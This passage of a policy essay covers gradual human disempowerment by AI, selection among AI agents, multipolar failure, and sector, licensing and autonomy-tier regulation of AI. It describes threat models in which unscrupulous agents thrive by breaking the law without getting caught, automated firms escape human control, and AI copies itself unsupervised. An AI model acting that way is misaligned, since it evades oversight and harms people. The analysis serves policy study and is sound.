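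Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can do harm as well as keep each of them in check. Voters can make governments regulate companies, for example, and public disapproval can restrain both. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes.

A remedy in one field can also create a weakness in another. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and a government taxes AI companies to support everyone. Citizens would then depend on the government for their income, and the government would depend on a few companies for its revenue. Ministers might worry more about the largest company threatening to move abroad than about a general strike.

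This shows that safeguards can fail together, but not that they will. People who lose their jobs can still vote to protect their position in the economy before the government stops needing them, and a great deal depends on whether voters act early.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion with an evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them for different uses, developers build new ones from old ones, and buyers favour those that work best. He expects the agents that spread most to be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

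In one of his examples, a careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The agent that is free to break the law has more options, so it tends to do better. Suppose 1% of agents are unscrupulous and their number grows 10% more per generation than the number of other agents. They become the majority after 49 generations, which takes about half a century if a generation lasts a year and less than a year if it lasts a week. But if inspectors remove a tenth of the unscrupulous agents in every generation, the unscrupulous share slowly falls.

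Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that people do the selecting. Breeders made many dog breeds docile by not breeding aggressive dogs, and developers likewise decide which AI systems to release and which to drop. Competition can even favour safety. Airlines compete on their safety records because passengers care about them, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

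Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. They also agree that AI systems could become as dangerous as Hendrycks fears if they "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision. Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this isn't about to happen.

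Their objection is convincing against the idea that AI will evolve selfish drives while people still choose which systems to copy, but it is weaker evidence that people will choose well. Airline passengers want planes to be safe because they would die in a crash. An insurer that buys an AI agent to assess claims will pick one that saves the insurer money, and the people whose claims it wrongly rejects have no part in the choice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats such poor choices as a danger even without selfish AI, because competition could push companies and armies to hand over control even though doing so is in nobody's interest.

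### Companies that trade with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines software that can do most of a manager's job, so that companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because they close deals faster than companies run by people. They replace their remaining staff, who leave with generous retirement packages, and eventually need nothing from outside their own network. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people recognize the harm, the network is too well defended to shut down, and it uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

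Critch tells the story several times with different details. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another, but the ending is the same because the slower companies always lose. In another version, some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance.

The story doesn't fully explain why companies that trade with one another would stop serving people. A steel company that sells only to robot makers still has shareholders who want dividends. In Critch's account, the companies pursue production for its own sake because their software learned roughly that goal in its early years. Owners still in control would correct this.

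However, they could give up control gradually. If a board reviews large deals once a week and its rivals' software closes them within an hour, the board may let its own software close deals without approval. Each such decision could make sense for the company, even if every board would prefer that they all slow down.

### A country that keeps people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. Suppose one country keeps human judges, teachers and managers, while its neighbours give the same work to AI at a quarter of the cost. The table sets national income at 100 and uses invented figures for each kind of work.

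| Work | Cost with people | Cost with AI | Saving the country forgoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Schools | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Management | 10.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 14.4 | 3.6 | 10.8 |

If the neighbours' displaced workers find equally productive jobs, the neighbours can produce 10.8 more of other things. Managers account for more than two-thirds of that. A country that kept humans only as judges and teachers would give up 3.3% of its income, which is less than two years of growth at 2%.

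Managers are also the most exposed to foreign rivals, since an exporter's managers compete with foreign ones every day. Judges face little foreign competition. Courts in London and Singapore compete to hear international business disputes, but criminal defendants can't choose to be tried in a country with faster courts.

The country could still trade even if its neighbours were better at everything. Suppose an hour of work makes ten chairs or ten lamps next door, but only five chairs or two lamps at home. If the home country makes five chairs and swaps them for three lamps, it gets one more lamp than it could have made itself. The neighbour gains too, because it spends 18 minutes making the lamps instead of 30 making the chairs. Because of this comparative advantage, the country's workers would still have something to sell, though they would earn less than their neighbours.

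Voters might accept a one-off loss of 10.8%. A difference in growth rates would be much more serious. If the neighbours grew by 15% a year, as in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, and the country grew by 2%, the neighbours would be 3.3 times as rich after ten years, even if they had started equally rich.

That would also make the country harder to defend. If its neighbours spent 3% of their income on their armed forces, a country of the same size would have to spend about 10% of its own to match them. Allies could help, and a country with human judges can still buy autonomous drones. But with drones, its government would depend on fewer soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order, so the country would lose one of the safeguards it was trying to keep.

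Emigration would probably harm the country less than one might expect, because its teachers and managers would have little reason to move to countries that had automated jobs like theirs. Investors and company founders might leave. If the richest 1% pay a fifth of all income tax and the country loses a quarter of that through emigration, its income tax revenue falls by 5%. More people would leave if neighbouring countries shared their new wealth with immigrants, but those governments would be tempted to reserve it for their own citizens.

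In return, the country would keep people who know how to run a court, a school and a business, and who could carry on if the neighbours' AI failed. It would also keep citizens whose taxed wages pay for the government. If automation worked well for the neighbours, the country could copy it later, whereas neighbours that had stopped training judges would need many years to go back.

It would have more trouble protecting its culture, since its children could talk to the same AI companions as children elsewhere. It would also have less influence over treaties and technology, and companies would look for ways around any law that reserved work for people. The Amish restrict technology far more strictly, and their numbers have grown for a century, but the United States defends them. A group of countries would have better prospects than one alone because they could trade with and protect one another.

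### Whether people would still have work and power

Comparative advantage also applies between people and AI. If computing power is scarce, companies will use AI where it is most valuable and hire people for other tasks, including some that AI could do better. This guarantees people some work, but not any minimum level of pay. If a company can run another copy of an AI for 50 cents an hour, it won't pay a person more than that for the same work. Wages would depend heavily on how scarce computing power remained.

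People may also want some services from other people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but fans still watch human players. If AI did everything else, workers' share of income would equal the share of spending that went to human services. A 40% share would be well below the roughly 60% that American workers have received for over a century. But if the economy tripled from 100 to 300, total wages would still double, from 60 to 120. Workers would earn much less if automated companies reinvested most of their income and bought little from people.

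Another objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so AI would work towards goals people had set. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to oversee, and that politicians might rely on it to tell them which laws to pass. They also doubt that owning property is enough to keep power, and cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners who lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But the entrepreneurs were also people, and many of the landowning families stayed rich for generations. The objection is fairly strong against the idea that everyone loses power to AI, but it doesn't show that people would keep power if they own no shares and their votes matter less than they used to.

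### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these gradual scenarios portray people as too passive, because their feedback loops only make matters worse and none leads people to resist. But new machines have often provoked revolts. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike and won rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organize than earlier workers.

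Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. European countries have stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies. In the paper, a "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by people expecting very powerful AI before anyone has built it. If that expectation frightened enough people, they might prevent the technology from being built.

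Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect governments with AI surveillance and automated police to be able to predict and suppress it. The historical evidence is inconclusive, since the Luddites lost. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power, and that society could follow the gradual path for years before unrest interrupted it. So resistance is likely, but workers may have to act early, because a strike hurts only employers who still need them.

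### The claim that full automation is inevitable

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. According to Fortune, they came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and its economic effects. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, whose arrival people can delay with barriers but not prevent. The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at Mechanize, so the three founders have an obvious interest in its conclusion, though that doesn't make them wrong.

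Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

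This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely stops an invention. It is weaker evidence on whether societies can hold back together, because a list of inventions leaves out everything that nobody built. It also shows little about how people use what they invent. Barnett and colleagues mention that separate civilizations invented the wheel, but in Mexico before the Spanish arrived, people had no horses or oxen to pull carts and seem to have put wheels mainly on small figurines.

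Barnett and colleagues also discuss technologies that people have restrained. They argue that countries could limit nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison, because nothing else is as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. But only nine countries have them today, others with the money and skill to build them have chosen not to, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

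The essay's conclusion is narrower than its title. It holds that people can't prevent a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although they may be able to delay or regulate it. That is plausible for AI as a whole, but it doesn't imply that every task will go to machines. In the example of the lone country, automating the courts saves 0.3% of national income, which is not an overwhelming advantage. By the essay's own test, competition should push exporters and armies to automate much more strongly than it pushes judges.

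Critics have also attacked the idea that nobody can steer technology. A rebuttal from the Cosmos Institute uses renewable energy as a model. Governments paid for solar panels long before the panels could compete with coal, which helped make them cheap. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit replies that humanity may become better at coordinating, so its past failures don't determine what it can do later. *Human agency at stake* discusses the argument that history can follow fixed laws and still be sensitive to accidents, so that different societies end up with different technologies.

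### AI could spread without people losing control

Barnett and colleagues think full automation would be good as well as inevitable. They expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that could substantially lengthen billions of lives, so delay would mean more deaths. But they don't explain how people without jobs would get a share of these benefits. Delay could be valuable if people used the time to secure that share, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible.

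*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by another believer in technological determinism, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if governments no longer need their citizens' labour, those citizens will have to depend on their rulers' kindness or whatever power they have left, and that neither is reliable. Kulveit and colleagues also agree with Mechanize's founders that competition strongly favours AI. They disagree about what happens to people afterwards, and the history of the telephone or the aluminium smelter can't settle that disagreement.

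To detect a loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These figures would mostly show how far AI had spread. A country could automate most of its work and still have voters who regularly remove its government, while an autocracy funded by oil could use hardly any AI. A more telling test would compare governments that get most of their revenue from AI companies with those that still tax wages, to see whether the former more often ignore what most voters want and stay in office anyway.

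## Restricting AI sector by sector

A sector restriction bars or limits AI in one field and allows it in others. Such a rule can relieve competitive pressure, because if the law stops every firm from automating a task, no firm needs to fear that its rivals will. It can also keep AI out of the most dangerous fields until people know more about the risks.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how long each sector should wait before adopting a new technology. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that produces more and improves faster. But the new technology may be dangerous, for example by spreading disinformation or helping cyberattackers. If it is, the harm appears at an unknown date, and some of the sectors using it by then can't switch back. Each year without harm makes people more confident that the technology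 is safe.

### How much danger a sector should accept

Suppose a sector produces $100 million a year with the old technology, growing by 1% a year, and would produce $150 million with the new one, growing by 3%. The discount rate, which converts future money into today's, is 5%. People see a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, there is a 10% chance each year that the harm appears, and a 50% chance that the sector then can't withdraw. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a 1% chance that the sector gets stuck with a harmful technology this year.

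A sector that gets stuck with the new technology loses everything it could have produced with the old one, which is worth $2.5 billion today (100 million divided by 0.05 − 0.01). It also goes on doing harm. If the yearly harm is δ times what the new technology produces, the harm exceeds the output by $150 million × (δ − 1) in the first year. That excess grows by 3% a year, so over all future years it is worth $7.5 billion × (δ − 1) today.

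A 1% chance of these losses costs $25 million + $75 million × (δ − 1) a year on average. Switching gains $50 million a year, so the sector should switch only if δ is below 1.33. Acemoglu and Lensman call this limit the damage threshold, L. Their general formula, slightly rearranged, is:

(L − α) / (ρ − gN) = (α − r) / (μλη) − r / (ρ − gO)

Here α measures how well the new technology suits the sector (1 in the example), r is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's (2/3), ρ is the discount rate, and gN and gO are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The yearly chance of getting stuck is μλη, where μ is the believed chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the chance that a dangerous technology's harm appears in a given year, and η is the chance that the sector can't withdraw.

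| Change to the example | Damage threshold L |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| People believe the risk is half as large | 2.00 |
| The new technology grows at 4% instead of 3% | 1.17 |
| The chance of being unable to withdraw is 5% instead of 50% | 7.33 |

Sectors that could do little harm should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. In the example, the probability people assign to the technology being dangerous would fall from 20% to 10% after about eight years without trouble. By then the threshold would have risen to about 2.4, because the new technology's lead would also have grown.

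A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the harm it can do grows along with it. The present value of the excess harm from a stuck sector is twice as high at 4% growth as at 3%. Faster growth also makes a safe technology more valuable, but most of that value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

This result depends on whether the harm grows as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their online appendix that if the harm stays the same size, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. An AI system that writes disinformation probably does more damage as it gets better. A system that reads X-rays should make fewer mistakes as it improves, so the argument for slowing down doesn't apply to it.

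In a numerical example with somewhat different assumptions, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. These figures are too uncertain to base policy on. The assumed chance of disaster is a guess based partly on a survey of AI researchers, and the formula works only if growth stays below the discount rate. It can't be applied to an economy that grows by 15% a year, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unless people discount the future by more than 15% a year.

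### Why firms switch too early and in the wrong order

Firms in the model follow the same rule, but they count only the harm they would suffer themselves. Suppose the threshold is 1.33 times a firm's output. A disaster at a social media company would do harm worth 4 times its output, of which the company would bear 1.1 times its output. At a hospital, the total harm would be 1.5 times its output, and the hospital would bear 1.4 times. Both should wait, because the total harm is above the threshold in each case. But the social media company's own share is below the threshold, so it switches before the hospital even though it is the more dangerous of the two.

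A single firm represents each sector, so none of this requires rivalry within a sector. A firm with a rival that might take its customers would have one more reason to switch early.

A single rule for every sector, such as the same charge on all uses of AI, can slow adoption by both the hospital and the social media company. But it can't make the hospital adopt first, because the social media company still expects to bear less of the harm it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose letting the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and making the others wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than leaving firms alone, provided that firms bear less than the full harm. But to find that version, a government has to know which sectors are dangerous.

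People also have to learn something while they wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the danger becomes known through the passage of time alone, as if researchers could find it in a laboratory. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use the technology. Experiments may show how a chatbot affects one student's essay, but not how teaching changes once every student has a chatbot.

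Suppose a year of using AI in some field brings a benefit of 1 but has a 30% chance of also doing harm of 4, for an average loss of 0.2. If that year reveals whether the AI is harmful, there is a 70% chance of a safe second year worth 1, and the two years together gain 0.5 on average. It is then better to start using the AI and withdraw it if it proves harmful. If nobody can withdraw it, the 30% chance of a second harmful year, with a net loss of 3, lowers the total by 0.9, to a loss of 0.4. In such cases Gans finds that limited early use can be better than either extreme, which is an argument for trying AI in a few hospitals or school districts before deciding for all of them.

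### Making firms pay for harm afterwards

Governments can also let firms use AI and make them pay for any harm it does. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares this liability with taxes and bans in cases where nobody yet knows which of two technologies is harmful. Liability does at least as well as a tax on the harmful technology, and the tax does at least as well as a ban on using it. A ban on research does worst.

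Liability works well because a firm that may have to pay damages considers the danger before any government has evidence of it, and pays nothing if the technology proves safe. A ban also removes the incentive to improve a harmful technology enough that its benefits outweigh the harm. However, Gans assumes that governments tax or ban a technology only after finding it harmful. A government willing to act on suspicion alone could do better than the bans in the model.

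Liability also fails when the harm is more than the company can pay for. Suppose an AI service earns a company $10 million and has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of harm. The company expects to pay $5 million and goes ahead, which is the right decision. If the possible harm is $5 billion, the expected harm is $50 million and the company should stop. But if the company has only $200 million to lose, it expects to pay $2 million, so it still goes ahead. Gans accepts this limit and concludes that bans may be best where the harm would be very large.

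To win damages, a victim also has to show what caused the harm. A patient who followed a chatbot's wrong diagnosis may be able to, but a pupil who never learned to write an essay probably can't. Replacing workers with machines is legal, so displaced workers usually have no claim, and liability does little to limit job losses even if it works well against dangerous products.

American lawmakers have so far been more willing to restrict AI than to extend liability. In 2026, many states considered bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed by midyear, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Older laws fill some of the gap. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with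 kids*.

### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in the first half of 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Most of these laws build on the states' long-standing power to decide who may practise as a therapist.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars the automation of a therapist's central task but lets AI assist with a good deal of the work. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. They may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep notes, but they need the client's written consent if AI records or transcribes a session. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may not talk to clients as a therapist would, make therapeutic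 decisions on its own or detect emotions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

The law aims to protect people in distress from unqualified providers. It covers anyone who serves Illinois residents, wherever the provider is based, as the law firm HeplerBroom advises its clients. If the state enforces the law, a company in another state can't easily undercut Illinois therapists, so they don't have to automate their sessions to keep up with its app.

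General chatbots are harder to keep out of therapy. The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and the maker of a general chatbot could argue that its product qualifies. Nevada's ban covers AI "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, as quoted in NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*. The Nevada Legislature's *AB406* (2025) also bars AI companies from suggesting that their systems can provide professional care. Tennessee's law applies only to AI that poses as a qualified mental health professional.

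People in most of these states can therefore still discuss personal problems, such as a divorce, with ChatGPT. Although the laws are meant to protect people, they may push them from apps that psychologists designed for therapy towards chatbots that weren't built for it.

The bans also have a downside for people who can't get a therapist. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* cites a randomized trial at Dartmouth in which people who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. That comparison matters because many people would otherwise be waiting for a therapist, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as one.

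Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives only weak support for a permanent ban here. A state can order an app off the market within days, and in the model a sector that can nearly always withdraw should accept much more risk. In the example, the threshold rose from 1.33 to 7.33. The stronger argument for caution is that a suicide can't be reversed, even if the app can be withdrawn. But since most states don't have such bans, researchers could compare what happens to people with similar problems in states with and without them. If a ban expired after a few years unless renewed, lawmakers could use those findings to decide whether to keep it.

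### Nurses, teachers and other licensed work

Other states have protected particular jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) lists restrictions on replacing nurses in Oregon and community college teachers in Illinois. Oregon's law reserves titles such as "registered nurse" for people, but it doesn't stop a hospital from giving software some of a nurse's tasks. The Illinois law requires a qualified person to teach each course and lets that person use AI to help.

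The risk from outside rivals depends on whether the work has to be done locally. A nurse in Idaho can't dress the wound of a patient in Portland, but a telephone advice line can be run from anywhere. Illinois students can enrol in an online course from a college in another state, or ask a chatbot to explain calculus. If enough of them do so, Illinois classes will close for lack of students, even though the law protects the teachers' role in them.

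Broader protections have mostly failed. Governors in California and Colorado vetoed bills requiring human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles, and California's governor also vetoed a bill that would have discouraged automation in the state's ports. Delivery companies compete partly on cost across state lines, so a state that requires human drivers when others don't has more to lose than one that lets only people use the title "nurse".

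The original version of New York's Senate Bill S7263 would have barred chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional may give, and let users sue for damages, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. It covered law, medicine, engineering, architecture and many other professions. Its reach depended heavily on the definition of "substantive". A company running a general chatbot could have been sued if the chatbot answered a question about a lease or a rash.

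As narrowed by its sponsors in May 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar a company from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, and telling users that they are talking to a machine would not excuse the company. A chatbot could apparently still explain a lease as long as it didn't pose as a lawyer. The bill went to the Senate's rules committee on June 5, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records no vote to pass it.

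New York has also shown that a legislature can write a rule that covers general chatbots. In October 2026 it banned a list of "unsafe" chatbot features in conversations with children, such as suggesting that the chatbot is real. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the law isn't limited to products sold as companions. A customer service bot is exempt only if it can't talk about anything else. This approach works because the law restricts how a chatbot behaves towards a group of users, whatever the subject. It would be much harder to list every sentence that counts as therapy or legal advice.

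### AI in schools

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

These bans address an unusual kind of automation, because having AI do the task defeats its purpose. Unlike a company, which wants a report it can use, a school assigns an essay because writing it teaches the student something.

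Students can also put competitive pressure on one another. Suppose a teacher gives the top grade to the best tenth of essays. A student who writes without help may lose that grade to classmates who use AI, even if all of them would learn more without it. If they all use it, nobody gains an advantage and everybody learns less. If students care enough about grades, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a ban that works would leave them all better off.

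But a ban at school doesn't stop students from using AI at home. Students who obey the ban may then lose out to classmates who don't, which is worse for them than having no ban. Schools can prevent this without having to detect AI by having students write graded essays in class. Students in the two cities also compete for university places with students from districts that allow AI. The ban gives the cities' students an advantage in entrance exams if AI causes the others to learn less, but if it helps them learn more, parents will soon demand that the ban end.

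Acemoglu and Lensman use secondary schools as an example of a field where AI might be impossible to remove, even if it turned out to harm learning. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban four months later, which suggests that the rule itself is easy to change. The habits of students and teachers may be much harder to reverse. A moratorium is more useful if some schools run careful trials in the meantime, because otherwise the city will learn little before it ends.

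### The European Union's lists of uses

The EU's AI Act is a single law that covers many sectors and sorts uses of AI by risk. Since February 2025 it has prohibited a short list of uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. On December 2, 2026, it also began to prohibit apps that make fake nude images of people.

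A longer list covers "high-risk" uses, which remain legal under certain conditions. They include AI that screens job applicants, grades students, decides who gets credit or welfare benefits, or helps judges apply the law. Suppliers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. These rules protect job applicants from bad decisions, but employers who follow them may still automate screening, even if recruiters lose their jobs.

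Most companies don't have to follow the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for others.

This order is nearly the reverse of what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. In their model, the dangerous sectors wait at first and adopt the technology once people are more confident that it is safe. In the EU, employers and banks can build AI into their routines now, and the strictest rules arrive later, when removing it will cost more. The delay gives companies time to prepare, and other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply. But companies that adopt AI before the deadline will have good reason to ask for another extension.

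The Act also covers foreign suppliers if people in the EU use their systems' output, so a European bank can't avoid the Act by buying its credit software from Texas instead of Berlin. But a European company selling in Texas may still compete there with rivals that don't have the costs of complying with the Act.

The Act also tries to cover general chatbots. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because somebody might use it to choose employees, but a company that adapts it for that purpose takes on the duties of a supplier. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models themselves. The law is much harder to enforce against a manager who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five than against a company that builds a recruitment product, because nobody else may know what the manager did.

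### Contracts that bind a whole industry

Unions can sometimes restrict automation without a new law. In 2025 the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf Coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association, signed a six-year contract with the employers' group there, a few months after a three-day strike. The contract bars port equipment that works without any human involvement and requires job protections when other new technology is introduced.

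A contract like this can solve a problem that rival firms can't solve among themselves. If the port operators had agreed with one another not to automate, they might have broken competition law, but US law largely exempts agreements that employers reach with a union over working conditions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubted that rival firms could enforce such a limit, but the union can, because its members see every new crane and can go on strike.

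Within the area that the contract covers, no terminal can gain an advantage by replacing its workers with fully automated cranes, but ports outside that area still can. Los Angeles and Long Beach already have automated terminals. A container from Asia to Chicago can arrive through either coast or through Canada, while goods for shops in New Jersey have fewer sensible routes. The dockworkers' bargaining power therefore depends heavily on geography. A union of translators or programmers has much less bargaining power, because a client can send a translation, for example, anywhere or have a chatbot do it.

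The contract mainly protects jobs, not the public. Keeping machines out can prevent waste or cause it, depending on what they cost. In the earlier example of a port, keeping out a $90 machine avoids a waste of $20 a day, because the machine would free labour worth only $70 elsewhere. If the machine cost $60, keeping it out would waste $10 a day. A ban on full automation would block both machines. Employers and the union can renegotiate the ban when the contract ends in 2030.

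### Whether the restrictions are protectionism

Critics say that many of these rules protect professionals from cheaper competition. In Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*, Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute called the original version of S7263 "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst". Some of the bill's supporters made statements that fit this criticism. The sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, introduced it in a package about the "urgent need to protect the workforce", and the head of the state's main union federation supported the package, saying that AI is no replacement for human judgment or jobs. A committee of lawyers also endorsed the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), and lawyers would have faced less competition if it had passed.

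Gonzalez (2026) replied in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that New York already makes it a crime for a person to pose as a doctor, and that chatbots should meet the same standard. This is a good defence of the amended bill, which targets impersonation, but a weaker one of the original, which would also have penalized a chatbot that gave sound advice and never claimed to be anything but software.

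Whether a rule does more good than harm doesn't depend on its supporters' motives. Suppose 1,000 tenants face eviction and only 200 can afford a lawyer. A chatbot advises the other 800 and gives good advice to nine in ten of them. Banning it would spare 80 tenants bad advice but deprive 720 of good advice. The ban helps tenants overall only if bad advice harms a tenant more than nine times as much as good advice helps one. That may be true of advice about drug doses, but it seems unlikely for most questions about leases.

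Support for such rules also extends beyond the unions' usual allies. Tech Policy Press (2026) found that both Republican- and Democratic-controlled states had passed laws on AI in mental health care and professional licensing. This is some evidence that lawmakers are worried about patients, but they may also be responding to therapists and lawyers, who vote and lobby in Republican states too.

Lawmakers can also legitimately protect jobs for their own sake if they are open about the downsides. Niloy Ray, a lawyer who advises employers on AI, told Bloomberg Government that bans on automation fail to account for the new work innovation creates, as when taxi drivers replaced the drivers of horse-drawn carriages. But a carriage driver who was sixty when taxis arrived may have gained little from the new jobs. A temporary restriction could help such a worker stay employed until retirement, but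 a permanent one would also keep the next generation in the old occupation.

A better test of a rule justified as protecting the public is whether AI could ever satisfy it. A foreign doctor can usually earn a licence by passing exams, and a new drug can go on sale after successful trials. The Illinois therapy law has no such route, so a chatbot that outperformed most therapists in large trials still couldn't legally provide therapy there until lawmakers changed the law. Illinois could instead license AI therapy for the conditions it treated well in trials, which could protect patients without shielding therapists from competition.

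## Limits on how general or autonomous AI may be

Sector rules are hard to apply to general chatbots. A government could instead restrict the systems themselves by banning anyone from building or running AI that could take over tasks in every field. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), regulating each use separately made sense when each AI system did one narrow job. The paper proposed a central regulator that would place stricter requirements on more capable models.

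### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, develops this idea in detail. He describes AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is how far a system can carry out long tasks without supervision. Generality is the range of tasks it can do, including tasks nobody trained it for. Intelligence is how well it does them, and a system counts as strong if it matches human experts.

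Aguirre singles out the combination because a system that lacks one of the properties is easier to manage. A self-driving car acts alone, but it only drives, so engineers know what to test. A chatbot may be knowledgeable about many subjects, but a person still has to act on its answers. A system that is strong in all three doesn't need anyone to act for it, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Aguirre adds that so far only people have combined all three, so such a system could replace them entirely.

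He sorts systems into five tiers of risk. A system weak in all three properties is in tier 0 and needs no approval. Systems strong in one, two or all three properties are in tiers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Tier 4 is for models that also exceed a cap on computing power. Nobody may build these until countries agree to raise the cap. The table applies the tiers to three examples. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

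| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier and main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong | Tier 1: nothing before training, possibly a safety case before release |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot without tools | Weak | Strong | Weak | Tier 1: the same |
| An agent that runs a sales department | Strong | Strong | Strong | Tier 3: official approval of a safety plan before training, then a safety case that guarantees limits on harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |

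Aguirre himself gives AlphaFold and GPT-4 these ratings. The sales agent's rating assumes that the agent is built on a leading general model. Telling that model to discuss only sales wouldn't make it narrow, because Aguirre uses "narrow" only for systems designed and trained for a fixed set of tasks.

Newer chatbots belong in a higher tier. Aguirre already counted OpenAI's o3 model as strong in intelligence, so a chatbot built on o3 would be in tier 2 even without tools. Its developer would have to register it and pay for independent safety audits. The chatbot might belong in tier 3, because Aguirre also treats a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so. A programmer can connect a chatbot to a company's email and customer database in an afternoon, which gives it much of what it needs to work as a sales agent.

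### Caps on computing power and strict liability

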